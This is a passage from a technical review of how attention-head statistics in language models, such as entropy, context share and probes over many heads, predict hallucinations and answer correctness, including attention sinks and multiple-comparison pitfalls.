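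A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a head statistic is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones and follows a bell curve in both groups. On its own, such a head has an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Averaging $n$ heads of this kind multiplies the gap, measured in standard deviations, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

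where $\rho$ is the correlation between the random variation in any two heads. With 100 heads and no correlation, the gap grows tenfold and the AUROC reaches 0.92. With a correlation of 0.1, the gap only triples and the AUROC is 0.67. Now discard half of the heads. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84 if they are uncorrelated, but only from 0.67 to 0.66 if they overlap. Overlap limits what a combination can achieve, and it also makes each head easy to replace.

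Real heads differ in strength, and some have higher values for wrong answers. Researchers therefore usually fit a probe instead of taking an average. The most common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k x_k\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the statistic of head $k$, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe to labelled answers sets the weights $w_k$, which can be negative. Many studies add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to exactly zero.

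### Attention to the words that constrain an answer

An early example is SAT Probe, from *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the publication dates. Earlier research suggested that a model retrieves facts at the name's tokens and that attention then carries them to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. If so, weak attention to the name might predict an error.

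The team tested three sizes of Llama 2 on more than 40,000 questions from ten datasets. For 13,631 questions about players' birth years, they measured how much information all the heads together moved from the name to the end of the prompt, without selecting particular heads. This measure combines attention weights with value vectors. When the questions were sorted by this measure, Llama 2 70B answered 31% correctly in the lowest fifth and 91% in the highest. The 13B model went from 6% to 65%, with most of the rise in the top fifth.

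SAT Probe uses only attention weights. For each head, it takes the largest weight from the last prompt token to any token of the constraint, which gives 5,120 numbers for the 70B model. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty combines these numbers. The table gives the AUROC for that model on the seven datasets whose questions have a single constraint, next to the probability that the model assigned to its own answer.

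| Question about | Attention probe | Answer probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players' birth years | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Football teams' founding years | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film directors | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Song performers | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Headquarters locations | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

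Across all three model sizes, answer probability had a higher AUROC than the attention probe in 14 of 21 cases. The probe did better in six, all about citizenship or mother tongue. Combining the two usually worked best, so the attention weights contain some information that the probability lacks.

Part of this information is how famous the subject is. Models are more often right about famous players, and a regression on the attention weights to a player's name predicted the player's popularity (the number of links on the WikiData page) with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. But fame doesn't explain all of the attention probe's performance. For birth years in the 70B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while popularity alone had 0.74.

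There is also some evidence that the signals in different heads overlap. In the two smaller models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues could drop roughly the later half of the layers for most datasets without making the predictions worse. In the 70B model, dropping the later layers reduced accuracy slightly.

### Keeping only some of the heads

Chuang and colleagues tested more directly how many heads a probe needs. Their detector, Lookback Lens, takes all 1,024 heads in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and averages each head's context share over a passage. A logistic regression then uses these averages to predict whether the source supports the passage. GPT-4o labeled the passages as supported or not.

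When the detector was trained and tested on the same task, its AUROC was 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summarisation. The passages in this test had known boundaries, so each was either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In a more realistic test, the detector judged every window of eight tokens, and a window counted as unsupported if any part of it was. The AUROC fell to 0.87 and 0.85.

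To see how the signal is distributed, they ranked the heads by the size of their weights in the full probe and trained new probes on only the top 10, 50 or 100. They also tried using only heads with positive weights, where a higher context share suggests a supported passage, or only heads with negative weights, where it suggests an unsupported one. They trained each probe on one task and tested it on the other, so all the scores are somewhat lower than those above.

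| AUROC | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Top 100 | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| Top 50 | 0.823 | 0.803 |
| Top 10 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| Top 10, positive weights only | 0.651 | 0.663 |
| Top 10, negative weights only | 0.595 | 0.664 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that the predictive power is not concentrated in a few heads. The first column supports this well, since the probe loses 0.14 when it is cut to ten heads. The second column supports it much less, because a probe limited to ten heads (about 1% of the total) loses less than 0.03, so the other 1,014 add very little.

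Ranking heads by their weights in a joint probe may also understate how well ten heads can predict output quality. If several heads carry the same information, logistic regression tends to divide the weight among them, so a head that predicts well alone can get a small weight and be left out of the top ten.

The results for positive and negative heads are clearer. At every size the team tried, heads of one sign did worse than a mix of both signs with the same number of heads. The team suggests that positive heads ground the text in the source, while negative heads keep the model consistent with what it has already written. If so, averaging context share over all heads would mix two opposite signals, and a probe is needed to separate them.

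No group of layers was sufficient either. Layers 13 to 16 were the best block of four, scoring 0.812 and 0.782 in the two directions, while layers 1 to 4 scored only 0.696 and 0.640. Each block contains 128 heads, yet 100 heads picked from the whole model did better than any block.

### Removing the strongest heads

If heads carry overlapping information, a probe should still predict quality after the heads it relies on most are removed. Van Dijk ran this test with a different statistic, the divergence from uniform attention, $D = \ln T - H$, which is high when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. Van Dijk computed $D$ for every head at each token of the answer, averaged it over the tokens and fed the averages into a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

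Van Dijk's test covered three open-weight models and four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), GSM8K (school math problems), and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model outputs only a letter. For all four, the label is whether the answer is correct.

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
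|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.906 | 0.835 | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.906 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.945 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.778 | 0.789 |

These are good results for a statistic that ignores where the attention goes, but the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA columns need some caution. TruthfulQA had only 272 questions per sample, which is few for a probe with one input per head. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results agree to three decimals in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, which suggests that one row is a copy of the other.

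van Dijk then took the TriviaQA probe for Llama 3.2 3B and removed the heads with the largest weights from its inputs.

| Inputs removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| 5 strongest heads | 0.857 |
| 10 strongest heads | 0.853 |
| 20 strongest heads | 0.862 |
| 50 strongest heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

Removing 50 heads did not lower the AUROC, which rose by 0.014. The rise probably means little, because it is smaller than the unexplained gap between the starting value of 0.858 and the 0.835 that the main results give for the same model and dataset. Using fewer inputs may also have reduced overfitting. Removing the entire middle third of the layers, which contains more than half of the heads that the probe selected for this model, lowered the AUROC by only 0.014.

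This result shows that the predictors are redundant, but it doesn't show how the model produces its answers. All the heads were working when Llama wrote its answers, and the 50 heads were removed only from the probe's inputs afterward. To find out whether the model needs those heads, a researcher would have to switch them off while it generates text.

The L1 penalty makes this kind of redundancy especially likely to appear. When several heads carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and set the weights on the others to zero. If that head is removed, a newly fitted probe can use one of the others instead.

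It is less clear what the probe picks up. Van Dijk expected uncertain models to have diffuse attention, but found that wrong answers more often had extreme peaks of concentrated attention. About 73% of the words with the most extreme values were named entities. But the AUROC dropped to 0.795 when van Dijk represented each head by its highest value in the answer instead of its average, so the peaks alone predict less well than the averages. The direction of the relationship also varies between heads, and van Dijk warns against simple rules such as "high divergence in a particular head implies an incorrect answer". The probe learns each head's direction from the labels, and it chose largely different heads for different datasets.

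### Why diffuse attention might accompany wrong answers

A theory that predicted the direction in advance would remove the need for labels. Ostmeier and colleagues propose one in their HeadEntropy method. It starts from how sensitive a head's attention weights are to changes in its scores.

Write the weights from one token as $p_i = e^{x_i}/S$, where $x_i$ are the scores and $S$ is the sum of all the exponentials. If one score rises slightly, its own weight changes at the rate

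$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{e^{x_i} S - e^{x_i} e^{x_i}}{S^2} = p_i(1-p_i)$$

If a different score $x_j$ rises, only $S$ grows, and $p_i$ shrinks at the rate $p_i p_j$. Together these rates form a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, with the entries $p_i(1-p_i)$ on its diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. The trace of the matrix is the sum of its diagonal:

$$\text{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

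This is the form of the 2-Rényi entropy described earlier, which was 0.70 for "France" in the toy head. The trace is 0 for a head that puts all its weight on one token and $1 - 1/T$ for a head that spreads its weight evenly over $T$ tokens.

The trace is a reasonable summary of the whole matrix because its parts cannot cancel. For any small change $v$ in the scores,

$$v^\top J v = \sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2$$

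This is the variance of $v$ under the attention weights, so it can't be negative. The matrix's eigenvalues can't be negative either, and the trace is their sum.

The link to correctness comes from training, which adjusts a head's scores using gradients that pass through $J$. If the trace is small, little of the gradient gets through, so further training would barely change the pattern. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that a correct answer relies on associations that training has reinforced many times, so the heads carrying them have settled into sharp patterns. Training would still change diffuse patterns, and an answer that relies on them is less likely to have a basis in the training data and more likely to be wrong.

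In their example, a parent asks whether a feverish child weighing 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet. The model recommends half a tablet, which is the right dose for that weight. But doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The proposed explanation is that training has settled the heads that connect weight to dose, while the attention that should connect the same weight to the warning about children is still diffuse.

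A sharp pattern resists change whether or not it is useful. A head that focuses firmly on the wrong token also receives a weak gradient, and a misconception a model has learned thoroughly could look as settled as a fact. The trace also covers only part of the process. As Ostmeier and colleagues note, the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they do not measure.

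They tested the idea on five saved copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small model, from different stages of its training. They ran each copy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions together with the correct answers, and recorded the probability of each answer and the trace in every head. For each pair of consecutive copies, they labelled the 10% of questions whose answers gained the most probability as "learned" and the 10% whose answers lost the most as "unlearned". The middle 80% served as a control group.

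On the learned questions, the trace fell below that of the control group at every step, with a pooled difference of −0.0035 and a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. On the unlearned questions, it moved with the control group. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the effect is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also follows the same questions over time, so it shows that attention tends to sharpen slightly as a model learns an answer. A finished model may not have sharper attention on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

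### Averaging every head

According to the theory, a higher trace in any head makes an output error more likely, so the simplest version of HeadEntropy needs no probe. It averages the trace over tokens and then over all heads, and predicts an error when the result is high. This average should fail if only a few heads are informative.

Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on 24 of the 25 combinations of five models and five datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions), FEVER (fact-checking claims) and MATH (mathematics problems). The mean AUROC was 0.736. By dataset, it ranged from 0.632 on FEVER to 0.879 on MATH. The differences between models were larger.

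| Model | AUROC of the plain average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.821 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.800 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 |

The score's results on the three Qwen3 models are some of the best evidence that the signal is spread over many heads. The score uses every head equally and needs no labels, yet it ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time on these models. On Llama 3.1 8B, its ranking is close to guessing. Llama is also the only one of the five models that does not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the cause open.

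Llama's heads nevertheless contain the information. A logistic regression on the same traces had an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA. The most likely explanation is that some of Llama's heads become more diffuse on wrong answers and others become sharper, so an equal average cancels much of the signal. The plain average of context share has a similar problem. Its mean AUROC was only 0.586 over the same models and datasets, and 0.376 on MATH, which is worse than guessing.

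Across all five models, the trace probe scored 0.867 when Ostmeier and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset. A probe on the model's hidden states (the full representation of each token in the final layer) scored 0.868, and one on context share scored 0.818. The trace probe can therefore match a probe that uses much richer information, although it uses just one number per head. When compared on the same datasets, the fitted probe scored 0.141 higher than the plain average, but almost none of that gain carried over to datasets it had not been trained on.

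Two further results are consistent with many overlapping signals. More flexible classifiers, including a neural network and a set of decision trees, did about as well as logistic regression in most cases, so interactions between heads seem to add little beyond the sum of their separate contributions. When the team started with the last layers and added five more at a time, the AUROC stopped rising well before they had included every layer.

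### How evenly the signal is spread

A probe that uses every head doesn't show that every head contributes, so researchers have to examine the heads one at a time. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, did this for previous-token weight in Mistral 7B. They asked the model for biographies and had GPT-4o split them into claims and check each one. For every head, they then calculated the correlation between a token's attention weight on the previous token and whether the token belongs to a false claim.

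Most heads show a negligible correlation, but a subset shows a moderate one, positive in some heads and negative in others. The correlations are strongest for the preceding token, as in the falcon example. Shelmanov and colleagues conclude that "a small number of attention heads" carries information about hallucinations. This fits poorly with the idea that nearly every head carries a little of the signal, although the subset could still include many heads.

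The labels probably make the correlations look weaker than they are. If the model writes that a singer won 20 Grammy Awards and only the number is wrong, every token in the claim is still labeled hallucinated. A head that reacts only to "20" would have a low correlation, because the other tokens in the claim look normal.

Shelmanov and colleagues built a detector, UHead, that combines signals from many heads. Despite its name, UHead is not an attention head but a small transformer with about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the language model. It takes as input the highest token probabilities and the attention weights from each token to the few tokens before it, in every head and layer. On the test biographies, UHead's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the probe on context share. Guessing would score 0.29, the share of claims that were false.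 On separate validation data, attention weights with token probabilities scored 0.642, and hidden states alone scored 0.582. Attention weights from a single middle layer also made a fairly strong detector, so the method doesn't need heads from every layer.

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the view that a single head can predict output quality. The best head might still be useful even if many heads carry the signal, and the tests described here were not designed to measure how well it predicts. Chuang and colleagues compared sets of ten or more heads, and van Dijk removed heads from a probe but did not test them individually. If 51 heads contain the same information, the probe works as well after 50 are removed, and the remaining head might be sufficient by itself. The removal test gives the same result whether the remaining heads predict well individually or only together.

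The calculation with 100 overlapping heads shows the same thing when one much better head is added. This head has a gap of 1 standard deviation between right and wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.76. The average of all 101 heads has an AUROC of only 0.67, and removing the better head barely changes that, even though that head alone predicts better than the average.

A simple experiment would decide between the two views. Researchers would choose the best head on one set of answers, test it on another, and compare it with a probe that uses the same statistic from every head. The ten-head results come closest to this test, and they favor different views on different tasks. The answer may also depend on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the plain average of the trace is nearly useless, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found that one selected head, combined with token probability, did as well as thirteen.

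## The case that attention weights are the wrong thing to measure

A head's contribution to the residual stream depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, but previous-token weight, context share and attention entropy use only the weights. Two heads with identical weights can therefore make very different contributions to the output. Critics of weight-based methods argue that a statistic meant to track output quality should be based on those contributions.

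### A large weight on an almost empty vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, state the objection precisely. They merge the value step and the final output matrix into one function $f$, so that the head's output at token $i$ becomes

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

They measure a token's contribution by the norm (length) of the weighted vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of by the weight $a_{ij}$ alone. Here $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would add to the residual stream if it received all the attention.

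Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token of a prompt, whose vector is nearly zero, and divides the other 0.1 between two city names.

| Token | Weight | Vector $f(x_j)$ | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | (0.02, 0) | (0.018, 0) |
| Paris | 0.09 | (5, 0) | (0.45, 0) |
| Rome | 0.01 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.05) |

The output is about (0.47, 0.05), and nearly all of it comes from "Paris". If the two small weights trade places, the output becomes (0.07, 0.45), and the head passes on mostly information about Rome. Attention entropy is the same in both cases, and so are context share and previous-token weight, as long as neither name is the latest token or the one before it. A model that confused the two cities could therefore make a factual error without changing any of these statistics.

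How often this matters depends on how much the vectors vary. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older language model with 144 heads that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads gave large weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, but these tokens contributed little. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Across all tokens, a vector's length was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average. Weights are therefore a reasonable guide to how much ordinary words contribute, but a bad guide for separators.

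Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights hardly varied with word frequency. Names tend to be rare and often determine whether an answer is correct, so weights may understate how much they contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German–English translation system by matching each translated word to the source word with either the largest attention weight or the largest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vectors. Fomicheva and colleagues computed entropy from the same kind of attention, so including the vectors might have strengthened their correlations with human ratings, though better word alignment doesn't guarantee better predictions of translation quality.

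### Attention sinks

In current models, the most common case of a large weight on a short vector is the attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had one, as did 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. The share falls in longer texts. Sinks depend little on the first token's meaning, since 91% of Llama 3's heads still had one when the input was a random string of tokens.

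The usual explanation for attention sinks is that a head's softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token holds anything relevant, so the spare weight goes to a token that has little effect on the head's output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in almost the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which gives it high scores, and that its value vector is very short. They also trained models with up to a billion parameters in which the weights didn't have to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-token sink to a small circuit that spans two blocks of the network. The circuit relies on the structure of causal attention and works without meaningful content.

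Attention sinks can badly distort head statistics. A real head that puts all its weight on the first token may read hardly any information from the prompt, but its statistics would look like those of a head focused firmly on the prompt. The toy head with this pattern had an entropy of 0 and a context share of 1.

But the weight on the sink can itself be informative. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that if the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output equals

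$$(1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \times (\text{the mixture of the other tokens})$$

The weights inside the mixture are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example above, the mixture is 90% "Paris" and 10% "Rome", and the head adds it at a tenth of full strength. The sink weight thus measures how much the head's output is reduced. This could explain why the heads that Bazarova and colleagues selected, many of which copy earlier text, often gave the first token a lot of weight in hallucinated answers.

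In some models, a statistic based on attention weights would miss how strongly each head contributes. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has no attention sink and multiplies each head's output by a separately computed gate that the attention weights don't include.

Some sinks also affect what the model computes. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern, so attention weights alone can't distinguish them. In one kind, the value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting it to zero changed little. In the other, the vector had a normal length and the head added roughly the same information to every position. Removing that information changed the model's representations.

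It is less clear how common working sinks are in language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that researchers have confirmed that sink tokens in BERT, Llama and OLMo have small value outputs. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence for working sinks in models that handle sound and video as well as text. Suppressing the sinks made two such models perform worse, but that result would also fit idle sinks, because a head without a sink has to put its attention somewhere else. Shifting each head's output towards the sink's value vector improved performance, which is harder to explain if that vector is empty.

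### Heads that contribute almost nothing

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared attention weights with head outputs directly. They wanted to know which measurement best identifies heads that a model can do without. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, using six basic scores:

| Calculated from | Sign that a head is inactive |
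|---|---|
| Attention weights | High average weight on the first token |
| Attention weights | Low average attention entropy |
| Value vectors | Short value vector for the first token |
| Value vectors | Short value vectors on average |
| Head output | Small output at the last token |
| Head output | Small output on average |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more, for a total of 12.

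A low score doesn't prove that a head is dispensable, so the team set the output of every flagged head to zero while a model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They chose the heads anew for each input and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

They could remove 4.6% of heads on average using first-token weight, and 12.2% using the best of the other 11 scores for each model. This comparison favours the other scores because it picks the best one separately for each model. The paper also compares single scores on three models. In that comparison, they could remove 8.6% of heads using average output size relative to the layer, and 2.6% using first-token weight. Measuring outputs therefore does have an advantage, though the first comparison exaggerates it somewhat.

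Relative output size was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and first-token weight for 3. Attention entropy was never the best on MMLU or on two other benchmarks. The gap between relative output size and first-token weight was widest in the three fine-tuned OLMo-2 models. In OLMo-2 Instruct, the team could remove 19.5% of heads using relative output size and 1.5% using first-token weight. OLMo-2 models often use a second sink token later in the text, which first-token weight misses.

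The same attention weight can also mean different things on different datasets. To flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2 Instruct, the team had to set the cut-off for first-token weight at 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Prompt length is a likely reason, since the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none. The cut-off for relative output size barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.44.

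These results concern which heads a model needs, but the attention weights of a head it doesn't need could still correlate with quality. Researchers have separately used probes to test whether head outputs predict correctness. For RAUQ, at least, replacing the weights with estimates of each head's contribution hardly changed the results.

### Does attention explain an output?

A related dispute began before today's chatbots. Researchers often displayed attention weights as highlighted words and treated the highlighting as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks (which process a text one word at a time) with a single attention layer on top.

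One of these networks gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, and its attention weights heavily emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction unchanged. They found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

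They found similar alternatives for many texts in classification and question answering. One exception was a network that identified diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its attention weights often changed a positive prediction considerably, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. They concluded that, in general, high attention weights don't show which words are responsible for a prediction.

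Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They trained complete models that imitated the original predictions with different attention, but the attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On three of six tasks, giving every word equal weight worked almost as well as learned attention, so little can be learned about attention from those tasks.

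Another of their experiments is more relevant to prediction. They took the attention weights from a trained recurrent network and used them in a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help that model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review excerpts | Film reviews |
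|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights beat both equal weights and the simple model's own weights on all four tasks. The weights from the network trained to attend differently did much worse on three of the tasks, even though on two of those, the review tasks, that network's own predictions were about as accurate as the original network's. Attention weights can therefore contain useful information even when the model could have reached the same prediction with different weights.

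A head statistic can predict quality without explaining it, as long as it tends to differ between good and bad outputs. In the falcon example, the drop in attention might have been a useful warning even if it had no effect on the wrong answer. Jain and Wallace changed the weights while holding everything else fixed, but a monitoring system reads the weights the model produced, which may reflect the same internal state that led to the error. Their result rules out concluding from a drop in a head's attention that the drop caused the wrong answer, but prediction doesn't require that conclusion.

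Their result does suggest that a correlation with quality could be fragile. If many attention patterns lead to the same output, retraining could change the pattern without changing the quality. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw some of this when they retrained the diabetes network from different random starting points and got quite different attention weights for patients without the disease. Fine-tuning an existing language model seems to disturb attention less. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the overall distributions of their head scores hardly changed between base models and fine-tuned versions, though individual heads might still have moved within those distributions.

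### The same head on ordinary text

Researchers usually select a head for its behaviour on one task, but a statistic from that head is easy to interpret only if the head behaves similarly elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool from Anthropic that displays a head's attention across a broad sample of text. The paper concludes from case studies in Claude Haiku 3.5 and earlier research that a head's behaviour on ordinary text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". It examines only a few heads closely, so "rarely" is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

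One of these heads was already known for helping the model work out the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two unrelated things on ordinary text. In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also links the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that they are distinct. Even this description was incomplete, because when the team varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

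In two of its three behaviours, this head attends to the previous token, so its average weight on that token would rise in an answer full of dates and long words. On a set of history questions, that average could correlate with correctness just because the model was more accurate about older events than recent ones, and the correlation might vanish on questions about cooking.

The token that receives the attention may also be misleading, because its position can hold information that the word itself doesn't reveal. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

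A third case is a head in Haiku that finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions, similar to the select-and-copy heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues used to answer such questions. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified the head, but none of the ordinary texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it generally finds content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, though they aren't certain. In free text, a high weight from such a head might indicate only that the model is repeating earlier text, whether or not that text is true.

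## Whether the correlations survive selection, length and averaging

A head unrelated to quality can still appear to predict it. With enough heads to choose from, one will match the quality labels by luck. Averaging outputs before comparing them can make a weak correlation look strong. Answer length or question difficulty can also influence both the head statistic and quality, so the two correlate without being more directly related. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect can be, and some published results hold up better than others when these effects are taken into account.

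### The best of 1,024 heads

Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and none of them is related to output quality. Each head's measured correlation with quality will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ scored outputs, or 0.1 for 100 outputs. The most extreme of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre. The head with the strongest correlation will therefore show a correlation of around 0.34, positive or negative, by chance alone.

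Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many heads by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of heads.

| Scored outputs | Threshold for one head chosen in advance | Typical best of 1,024 worthless heads | Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
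| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Small samples also make useful heads hard to identify. If one head has a true correlation of 0.2 with quality, at least one unrelated head will usually show a stronger correlation in a sample of 100 outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the useful head will nearly always show the strongest correlation.

This weakens one comparison in the work on RAUQ, the method that combines token probability with one head per layer. Picking the best head in each layer from 100 labelled examples did no better than the label-free rule, which suggested that the rule was close to optimal. But even if none of the 32 heads in a layer were predictive, the best of them would show a correlation of about 0.23 by chance in a sample of that size, so 100 labels may have been too few to identify the best head. The label-free rule does have the advantage that chance patterns in the labels can't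 affect its choice. A stronger signal needs fewer labels. TOHA, the graph-based detector, had AUROCs near 0.9 on short answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 if half of the answers are correct, so 100 labels could be enough to find its heads.

Many real heads behave alike, so they are not independent. If 1,024 heads act like 100 independent ones, the best worthless head reaches a correlation of about 0.27 instead of 0.34 with 100 outputs, and the Bonferroni threshold is stricter than necessary. The effective number of heads is hard to know, but a permutation test doesn't require it. Researchers shuffle the quality labels, recompute all 1,024 correlations, record the largest and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling the labels leaves the similarities between heads intact. If the real best head beats 95% of the recorded maximums, luck is an unlikely explanation. A cluster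 of agreeing heads doesn't confirm the result, because when one worthless head matches the labels by luck, similar heads will too.

Researchers still need to test the head they choose on fresh data. Even a useful head tends to look better on the outputs they used to choose it, because luck was part of why they chose it. That luck doesn't carry over to new outputs, so a worthless head's correlation will average zero and the ordinary threshold for a single head applies.

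Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, ran this kind of check on two models that describe images. They measured how each head's attention shifts among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text generated so far when the model mentions something that isn't in the image. The 10% of heads that changed most in one part of the data accounted for 21–33% of the total change in the other part, compared with 10–12% in a permutation test. Some heads in these models therefore react consistently to hallucinations, although the test concerned a group of heads and not a single one.

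The translation results of Fomicheva and colleagues are also too strong for selection to explain. Their two transformer designs have six decoder layers, each with 8 or 16 heads that attend to the source sentence. That gives 48 heads for most language pairs and 96 for Nepali and Sinhala. With 1,000 test sentences, the best of 48 heads unrelated to quality would have a correlation of about 0.08, and the best of 96 about 0.09. The Bonferroni thresholds are about 0.10 and 0.11. The weakest of the six reported best heads, for English–Chinese, has a correlation of 0.168.

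Selection could, however, explain some of the smaller differences. If all 48 heads had the same true correlation, the best would still appear up to 0.07 better than a typical one by chance. The small lead of the best English–German head over sequence probability is within that range, as is the 0.056 lead of the best English–Chinese head over the average across heads. For Romanian–English, the lead over the average is 0.254, which is far too large to be chance. Fomicheva and colleagues also had a development set of 1,000 sentences per language pair. If they chose the heads on that set, selection did not inflate the test correlations, but they don't specify which set they used.

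### Averaged outputs and extreme examples

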